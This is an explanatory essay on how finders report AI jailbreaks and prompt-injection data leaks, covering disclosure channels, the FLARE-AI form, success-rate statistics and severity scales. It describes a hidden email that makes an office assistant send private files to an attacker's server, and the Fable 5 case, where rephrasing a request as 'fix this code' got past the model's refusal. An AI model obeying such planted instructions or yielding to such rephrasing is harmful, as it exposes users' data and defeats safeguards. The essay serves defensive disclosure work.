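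The endless number of possible wordings also matters less when the developer can close the route by which data leaves. Google's argument is stronger for training-data extraction, because nobody can list every prompt that might make a model output memorised data.

Duplicate reports are mainly a reason not to pay for jailbreaks. Google could still read and acknowledge reports without paying. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports to its cyber programme, so it doesn't need to decide who reported an issue first.

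Google also describes the difficulty of reproducing reported problems, which applies to data leaks as much as to jailbreaks. When its staff couldn't reproduce one, they couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the exploit worked only once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who tries an exploit 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work. Even so, about one in six of the 140 or so AI reports from the first year led to a fix, which was close to the rate for Google's reward programme as a whole.

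### What happens to excluded reports

Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context, which engineers need to diagnose the problem. This helps because Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video.

The buttons are much less useful to someone with a serious finding. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that had produced it. They got no acknowledgement and no way to track their report. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

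Sending a full report to a safety team may work no better. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of several very harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

This is one report, described by a finder who is campaigning for better channels, and SpaceXAI may have read it and acted on it. But a finder who gets no reply can't tell whether a fix is coming. A data leak filed as a "model issue" could end up in the same inbox, and the people whose data is exposed would not know.

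The essay suggests that companies may avoid answering for fear of lawsuits, because a record that they knew of a risk could later help prove negligence. It offers no direct evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI, and acknowledges that the cause may be understaffing or disorganisation. People who find exploits can sometimes get a company's attention through someone they know there, but most people don't have such contacts, and many jailbreakers simply post their findings on X.

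Even Anthropic promises little more than to welcome reports sent to its email address. Because that address exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer. But their underlying complaint still holds, because an address is of limited use to a researcher if nobody has promised to reply.

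Eight companies in the study by Piao and colleagues, including OpenAI at the time, excluded AI problems from their formal programmes but accepted reports of them through a separate form or address, without rewards. The study doesn't establish who reads these reports. If they go to data scientists while ordinary bugs go to software engineers, a leak that requires changes to both the model and the code around it could easily reach only one of the two teams needed to fix it.

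The excluded problems are common in public records of AI failures. Piao and colleagues compared the companies' rules with 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. Privacy breaches made up 11%. That figure may well be too low, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage and companies can fix leaks quietly.

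### When a chatbot runs on another company's model

Suppose someone asks a shop's support chatbot about her order and gets another customer's address. The shop wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the order database, but rents the model from a large developer. She has to work out which company can fix the problem.

In this case it's probably the shop, which can stop the leak without changing the model by limiting the chatbot to the logged-in customer's orders. But if the chatbot recites phone numbers from its training text, the shop can only filter the answers or switch the chatbot off, and the model's developer has to deal with the cause. If data leaks because the chat window loads an image from an attacker's site, whoever made the window has to fix it, and that may be a third company.

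These cases can look much the same from the outside, and the finder may not know whose model the shop uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies like the shop either accept reports and forward the relevant ones to the model's developer, or name the AI services they use and direct finders to those services' rules. Either would help, but forwarding is better for the finder because she doesn't have to diagnose a system she can't see inside.

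Many companies that deploy AI don't seem ready to accept reports of prompt exploits. The study left out companies that only add a chatbot to their website, but a preliminary check suggested that smaller companies using ready-made AI hadn't yet written rules for AI vulnerabilities. Some larger companies explicitly refuse reports. Skroutz, a shopping site, excluded its chatbot from its bounty programme, and Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems. Nubank, a bank, also had an exclusion, which it described as temporary.

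Both companies may therefore reject a report. The shop may blame the model, while the developer may reply that persuading a chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions is a jailbreak and out of scope. The finder can make this less likely by explaining what data the chatbot revealed and, if she can, by trying the same prompt with invented data on the developer's own product, within its testing rules. If the prompt works there too, the developer's product is also vulnerable, and she should tell the developer.

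She should write to the shop first, even if she suspects the model is at fault. The shop can disconnect the order database the same day, and it's in the best position to find out whose addresses the chatbot has already given away.

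## What a report contains and how it reaches every affected company

The shop in the last example can disconnect its order database after seeing one screenshot. A large developer needs much more detail, because the same model may be running in many products at once. People use Claude, for instance, on Anthropic's website, inside other companies' products such as Cursor, and through the API, which lets outside software call the model. Claude also comes in several versions and modes. Developers told Longpre and colleagues, who designed the FLARE-AI reporting form, that they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the location, which affects which laws apply. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

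For the office assistant and its hidden email, a good report would contain:

- the product, model and version, the settings in use, and the time of each attempt
- the access route and the country
- the tools connected to the assistant, and which of them could act without the user's approval
- the full text of the email and of the user's question, in a form that engineers can copy
- the number of attempts and the number that succeeded
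- the data that left, whose it was and where it went
- who else knows, and whether anyone has published the exploit or plans to

The assistant's tools are worth listing in a report because an email that makes one assistant expose data may be harmless to another that can't open web addresses. An identifier for the chat session is also worth including, since engineers can use it to look up the assistant's actions in their logs. Those logs may be the only evidence left if the exploit no longer works by the time someone tests it. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a way to generate a link to the session automatically.

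Recipients said the last item on the list was critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a field for it, so on any other form the finder should put it in the opening lines.

The finder can usually leave out the flaw's cause. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that an outsider could tell whether it came from the training data or the system prompt, and a confident wrong guess might send the report to the wrong team.

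A report of an ongoing attack needs different details, such as when the attack began and who has lost data. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security, with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. One of its two checklists is for ongoing attacks, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

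### Proving a leak with invented data

A finder can usually prove that a product leaks private data without accessing anyone else's. The researcher with the office assistant already has a test account full of invented documents. She should put a different string in each one, such as a fictitious client's name followed by ten random digits, and send the email from a second account of her own. If one of these strings appears in her server's log, the assistant almost certainly read the document containing it, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same ten digits by chance.

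The strings also show which sources leak. If strings from the mailbox arrive but those from the shared drive don't, the engineers know to start with the mailbox. They can also search their own logs for the same strings.

She could test the shop's chatbot in much the same way, by placing an order from each of two accounts and using one account to ask the chatbot about the other's order. But if the chatbot has already shown her a stranger's address, she has enough proof and should stop testing. She should black out the address in her screenshot, because the report may pass through several organisations and an unedited screenshot would show the address to all of them. She should also give the shop the time of the chat so that its staff can find the record themselves. FLARE-AI's design includes automatic scanning of free-text fields for personal data, which should catch some of what finders forget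 to remove, but she can't rely on it to catch an address in an image.

Test accounts don't help with training-data extraction, because the personal data is already in the model. A finder could instead show that a prompt makes the model recite text that contains no personal data, such as a software licence or a page of an old novel, but this doesn't show whether the prompt would also extract phone numbers. She could also try to extract her own published contact details. That would be good evidence if it worked, but a failure would mean little, because the model may not have been trained on them or may have memorised other people's instead. It is usually safest to send the developer the prompt after the first plausible result and let its staff, who have the training data, run the larger test.

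### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the researcher sends her email 20 times and the assistant leaks the files 14 times. The observed success rate is 70%, above OpenAI's 50% threshold, but the sample is small enough that an exploit that works half the time could produce 14 successes by chance.

A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p̂* the proportion that succeeded, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

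(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 to 0.16 |

Fifteen successes are therefore the fewest that establish a rate above 50%. A company shouldn't treat a report with 14 very differently from one with 15, and a finder with 14 should run more attempts. With 100 attempts, 60 successes are just enough, because the lower end of the interval is then 0.502.

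The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same. The researcher should therefore start a new chat for each attempt, with the assistant's memory cleared, and finish before the developer changes the model. She should also choose the number of attempts in advance, because stopping when the total looks good overstates the rate. Trying thirty wordings and reporting the best one's score also overstates it, unless that score comes from a new set of attempts.

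The last row of the table is for the developer. If an engineer tries an exploit 20 times and it never works, its true success rate could still be as high as 16%. If an exploit works 1% of the time, an engineer needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Developers can automate those attempts on their own systems much more easily than an outsider can. A reply of "could not reproduce" is of little use to the finder unless it includes the number of attempts.

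An exploit that works only 1% of the time can still do a lot of damage at scale. If an attacker sends it to 10,000 mailboxes, the expected number of leaks is 100. This assumes that every recipient asks the assistant something that makes it read the email, which is likely if a request to summarize the day's mail is enough and less likely if it takes an unusual request. The finder should therefore report what the user has to do as well as how often the attack works.

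### FLARE-AI and the forms it is meant to connect

A finder who has all this information still has to fit it into somebody's form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI failures. The number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, nine have some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. These are seven of the systems, as Longpre and colleagues recorded them:

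| System | Whose products | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI rewards | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

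A finder who wants to reach several companies can either use a form that accepts reports about any company's product, which is generally longer, or fill in each company's form separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many of the AI researchers their team spoke to didn't know that the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or CISA.

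FLARE-AI is an attempt to replace this with one form. The team presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers and four for coordination bodies such as CERT/CC, while 14 were academics. Finders wanted a short form and warned that a long one would put people off, but recipients wanted more detail.

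The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to and which questions appear next. The researcher with the office assistant would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and would then see the questions for a vulnerability.

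Only six fields are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the date and time. Up to 30 fields are available to people who want to give more. Steps to reproduce, session identifiers, statistics and plans for publication are all optional, so a valid report can lack most of what developers said they needed. This is probably the right choice, since a developer can ask for the rest. But contact details are optional too, and if the reporter left none, the developer may have no way to get the missing information.

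The first question is also easy to get wrong. In Longpre and colleagues' example report, the reporter describes extracting part of an OpenAI model in what is plainly an experiment, but marks it as having caused real-world harm. A coordinator who accepted that answer would handle a vulnerability as an incident.

The finished report is a machine-readable file in JSON or in JSON-LD, a version of JSON that also records how the items relate to each other. If the finder names a model, FLARE-AI can add the model's developer to the suggested recipients, along with suitable coordinators and databases. It can also convert the report into other formats, including CERT/CC's. The finder chooses which recipients to keep, and can instead download the file and send it herself.

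It isn't known whether any of this leads to more reports or faster repairs. In early tests, security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team then fixed. Those sessions tested whether people could use the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

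Adoption is also hard to judge. The paper describes sending reports to a choice of dozens of organisations, but when FLARE-AI launched as a demo on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote that it could deliver them to only a few. CERT/CC has since described a connection to its own system. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published figures on how many reports have been sent or announced that routing to the large developers is fully working.

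### When a flaw affects several companies

Suppose the hidden email works on three companies' office assistants, but the researcher has tested only one. If she reports it only to that company, the other two may never hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

Someone who finds an exploit could report it to CERT/CC through its online system, VINCE. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, also set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (Lucariello, 2023) reported that people could send the team AI vulnerabilities as well as attacks. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, says that a finder may spot a problem in one system without checking whether other companies' products share the weakness. Her team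 and CERT/CC can check this.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains what happens to a report from FLARE-AI. Staff from CERT/CC and the AI team review it and, if it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also assign a CVE and publish a note to inform users. This helps when data is at risk, because a hospital that has connected an affected assistant to its email may learn of the problem from the note even if its supplier says nothing.

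CERT/CC still has to know which companies to contact. That's easy when a weakness affects three named products. If the weakness may affect any assistant that reads mail and loads images, CERT/CC would need a list of such products, and it had no equivalent list when it tried to warn the users of gradient descent.

The largest developers also have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and adversarial inputs among the vulnerabilities covered. Sharing is voluntary, but the Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Developers therefore share some findings with competitors, although Longpre and colleagues could see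 little sign of it from outside.

The finder can't see what Frontier Model Forum members share through the channel either, so she doesn't know whether they shared her report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

The agreement also leaves out many companies. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a subcommittee hearing in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That excludes SpaceXAI and the thousands of firms that build products on rented models. The agreement covers problems unique to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It's unclear whether a leak caused partly by the way a product loads images would qualify, although another company could have made the same kind of mistake.

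Several people have therefore proposed a new body. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to route standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI provides a standard report and routes it, but leaves coordination to organisations such as CERT/CC.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for exploits of AI models. It would accept reports year-round from users and researchers, after checking who they are, and grade each report by one published standard with help from outside specialists. It would notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share fixes. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that the developers contribute to, and publish how many exploits it had received and how long each developer took to fix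 them.

Notifying every affected company at once is the most useful part of this plan for a shared flaw. No company could keep a report to itself while its competitors' users stayed exposed, and outsiders could see from the figures which companies were slow. It would also remove a problem for finders in private bounty programmes, who may not know whether their agreements allow them to warn a second company.

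But Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan was meant for jailbreaks and fits data leaks less well. They propose notifying developers and governments, but the organisation that most needs to know about a leak may be a deployer, such as the law firm whose files the assistant sent out. Identity checks make sense for people handling weapons-related prompts, but they would turn away someone who wants to report a leaking chatbot anonymously. And if the developers pay for the fund, the clearinghouse will need protection against losing its income when it publishes unflattering figures.

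### What the US clearinghouse accepts

The United States already has what is called an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but it does a different job. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and it opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, and CISA and other agencies help run it.

The "AI" in the title refers mainly to how people find the flaws. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find weaknesses in ordinary software far faster than people can repair them, and the clearinghouse is meant to handle the volume. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* lists its tasks as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, checking the results, and prioritising repairs. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* also describes it as dealing with vulnerabilities found using AI tools. The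 official launch statement, the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), mentions software, networks and patches but not prompt injection or jailbreaks.

The clearinghouse is for software vulnerabilities, and the government has not said publicly whether it accepts prompt exploits, but the law behind it is broad. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes a statutory definition of a security vulnerability that covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. An email that gets an assistant to send out private files seems to fit. A jailbreak that exposes no data fits only if a model's refusal to answer counts as a security control, which is debatable. The same law gives CISA authority over vulnerabilities "relating to critical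 infrastructure", so the case for CISA handling a leak is stronger if the assistant belongs to a hospital than if it belongs to a shop.

In practice, a finder can avoid the question because Gold Eagle works through VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses for AI flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, cites CISA's instruction to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure and notes that active incidents belong in existing incident channels. The researcher with the hidden email should therefore send CERT/CC an ordinary report. If her exploit also depends on a software fault, such as the open forwarding in SearchLeak, she should describe that fault separately, because staff who deal mostly with software will recognise it at once.

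Gold Eagle may still affect how soon anyone reads a report. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the funding for the analysts a programme of this size needs. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. In late October a CISA official, Jay Gazlay, said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them first. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he also said that most vulnerabilities can safely be ignored and that he needs proof before telling anyone to act.

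This is a sensible way to handle many minor software bugs, but it could work badly for a prompt exploit. An automated sorter might try the email once, get no result and give the report low priority. A finder can make this less likely by giving the number of attempts and attaching a log that shows the invented data arriving.

### The case against central intake

Any organization that collects reports before companies have fixed the flaws will hold a list of ways to attack their products. Moussouris calls such a store a "juicy target", since a hacker who breaks into it wouldn't need to attack each company separately. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their paper. People with legitimate access are also a danger. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, says the biggest risk is sharing sensitive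 vulnerabilities without knowing who will see them or how they may be used.

Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury took some systems at its financial-crime bureau offline after a break-in. This is a reason to ask how the department in charge of Gold Eagle would protect any copies it receives. It doesn't show that Gold Eagle's data is at risk, since Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE and nobody has linked the break-in to the clearinghouse.

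The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients, even without a central store. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report before the fix, the chance of at least one leak among twelve recipients is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. The 2% is invented, and the real figure surely differs between a large developer's security team and a small company's shared inbox.

FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. The finder can fill in the form and download the report, and nobody else receives it unless she sends it. The design also lets developers see the full technical details while public databases get only what is fit to publish.

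Storing no reports removes one target, but the recipients' copies are as exposed as before. If a finder sends the report to CERT/CC, it goes into VINCE with all the others. Without a record of past reports, finders also can't learn from the system that someone else reported the same exploit last week, and researchers can't use it to learn whether the system has helped. Longpre and colleagues also describe letting recipients search for reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store them.

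These objections apply more to sending everyone the working exploit than to telling everyone that a problem exists. The researcher could send the full email to CERT/CC and the company whose assistant she tested. She could tell the other two companies only that an assistant like theirs can leak mail through web addresses, and offer the rest to a named person on their security teams. This takes a day or two longer and may still give a careless recipient a hint, but a company that can't name someone to receive the exploit probably shouldn't be sent it.

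## Judging how serious an exploit is

After a developer confirms a report, someone has to decide how serious the problem is, and most later steps depend on that decision. Engineers may work through the night on a severe leak and leave a minor one for next month. The decision also affects the finder's reward, whether the company warns its customers or a government agency, and how long it asks the finder to keep quiet.

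Finders and developers don't always agree on how serious an exploit is. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many developers' models before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even with FAR.AI's contacts, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

### Scoring the hidden email with CVSS

The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and higher scores are critical. In version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions, and each answer is converted into a number.

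Five of the answers are fairly easy to give for the email that makes an office assistant send out private files. The attacker works over the internet (attack vector, AV = 0.85) and needs no account on the victim's system (privileges required, PR = 0.85). Private files get out, so the loss of confidentiality is high (C = 0.56). The email doesn't alter any files or stop anything from working, so integrity and availability score zero (I = A = 0).

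The other three are harder:

- **Attack complexity (AC).** This is low (0.77) if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high (0.44) if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The researcher's email worked 14 times out of 20. The attacker can't control how the model responds, which points to high, but can send another email for nothing, which points to low. Low seems the better answer for an attack that is so cheap to repeat.
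- **User interaction (UI).** This is 0.85 if nobody but the attacker has to do anything, and 0.62 otherwise. The victim didn't click on anything, but did ask for a summary of the morning's mail.
- **Scope.** This asks whether a flaw in one component harms another that a different authority controls. If the assistant and the mailbox are one product, the scope is unchanged. If the assistant also opens a shared drive that another company runs, the scope has arguably changed.

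When the scope is unchanged, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

With low complexity and some user interaction, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84, which gives a score of 6.5. A changed scope raises the result through a slightly different formula. The possible scores for this one email are:

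| Complexity | User interaction | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Low | Required | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| High | None | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| High | Required | 5.3 | 6.1 |

Competent people could therefore score the same email anywhere from 5.3 to 8.6. The highest score would rise to 9.3, which is critical, if the scorer also decided that the hidden instructions slightly corrupt the assistant's work. Microsoft gave that score to EchoLeak, the Copilot leak that Aim Labs found.

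CVSS 4.0 deals with some of this. It separates passive from active user interaction, replaces scope with separate metrics for harm to other systems, and accounts for attacks that may need several attempts. But it still has nowhere to record that an exploit works 70% of the time, so a finder should report the success rate next to the score.

CVSS also captures little about the exposed data. It rates confidentiality loss only as none, low or high, and has no field for the number of people affected. If the email exposed one client's address, a scorer might choose low, and the score would fall from 6.5 to 4.3. Deployers can adjust a score for their own circumstances. A law firm that gives confidentiality the highest importance would raise the 6.5 to 8.3. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* predicts that most organisations won't make these adjustments, since most never did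 for ordinary software.

The same article criticises the use of CVSS to decide what to fix first, because the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CISA now bases federal repair deadlines on SSVC, a decision framework, instead of CVSS. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. But EPSS only scores flaws that have a CVE, so it has no estimate for a leak that a developer fixes on its own servers without issuing one.

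### Scales made for AI

Two criteria in Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems matter for data leaks: whether an injection exposes another user's data, and whether the victim has to do anything. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that Microsoft's bounty programme excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information. The office assistant's leak is easier to rate with these rules than with CVSS because they focus on the victim.

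OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader scale called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8 as a numerical system that covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as prompt exploits. The system focuses first on agents, which suits data leaks because an agent's tools largely determine what can leak. AIVSS isn't finished, so a finder who includes a score should also explain how she reached it.

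0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, has a formula for jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the score as

10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

where BV is the share of tested vendors affected, BM is the share of tested models affected, and RT and FD measure how easily the jailbreak adapts to other subjects and how dangerous its output is. All four run from 0 to 1. The formula rewards jailbreaks that work widely, which makes sense for a programme interested in weaknesses common to many models. It would be misleading for a data leak. An exploit that affected one of five vendors and one of ten models could score at most 6.65, even if that vendor's product held the mail of half the country's hospitals.

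### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak took a widely used AI model offline for more than two weeks. The jailbreak exposed no private data, but it led to the severity scale that the largest developers are now working on.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at hacking. The company gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work and put Fable 5 on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers to filter out dangerous requests.

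Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the researchers' paper, gives the fullest outside description in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She reports that the researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

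Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about the finding on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

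The written order arrived that afternoon. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. In later tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

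Anthropic had much to gain from that result, so it matters whether anyone else agreed. Moussouris agreed, arguing that the researchers had only asked for ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to be removed. They wrote that other models could do similar reviews, which they were well placed to judge from their own work. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so the letter is weaker evidence about what the Amazon researchers had found.

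The government never published a technical case, so its side is harder to assess. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government wouldn't have acted if the company had fixed the jailbreak or paused access. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the exact severity as still contested on 26 June, two weeks after the order.

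Anthropic and administration officials seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic compared what had got through its safeguards with what other models would do. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't threats because they fell short of Mythos, which suggests that officials were more concerned about what the safeguards were holding back. A failure can be a useful warning even if nothing dangerous gets through. But one harmless failure is weak evidence of whether an attacker could get further, and the public evidence doesn't show that anyone had.

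The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. CyberScoop reports that this followed weeks of negotiation and an agreement with the Commerce Department on new safeguards. Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. This partly bore out Moussouris's warning that any attempt at a fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

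### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, so it drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published the scale in July along with the cyber jailbreak reporting channel. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below.

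The grade depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different attacks it helps with. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder is keeping secret, gets 0.

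The grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the result is CJS-0. Graders can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, if it is worse when combined with another open finding, or if it has produced a single very dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

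The raise-only rule stops a company from lowering a score after the calculation, but not from choosing low scores at the start. This matters most for capability gain, where a zero ends the process. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored zero. Anthropic wrote the rule that produces this result, which is a little awkward, but outsiders can at least check a zero by giving the same task to other models.

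Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) also describes a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, which is CJS-4, and an SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

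Including discoverability in a severity score gives finders an odd incentive to publish. A jailbreak scores lower if its finder reports it privately and tells nobody else than if the finder posts the technique online. The lower score is accurate while the technique stays secret, but other people may find it independently. A developer that uses the score to set a repair deadline should therefore consider what the score would be if the technique became public.

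Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. If someone were using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic would start putting defences in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want a shared plan for responding as well as a common score.

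In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a very similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3, which combine into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works across two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

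### Why a data leak needs different questions

Neither scale can grade the office assistant's leak. An attacker who receives a law firm's files hasn't learned to do anything new, so the capability gain is zero and the leak is CJS-0. Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, so the zero isn't a mistake. The Forum's framework uses ordinary measures, such as standard security ratings, for findings with a zero. For a leak, that means going back to CVSS and its three confidentiality levels.

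The moving baseline, which judges an exploit against what other models already allow, would also be wrong for private data. A patient's diagnosis is no less private because five other assistants leak diagnoses too, and the shared weakness puts more patients at risk. Help with hacking, by contrast, matters less once every other model offers it.

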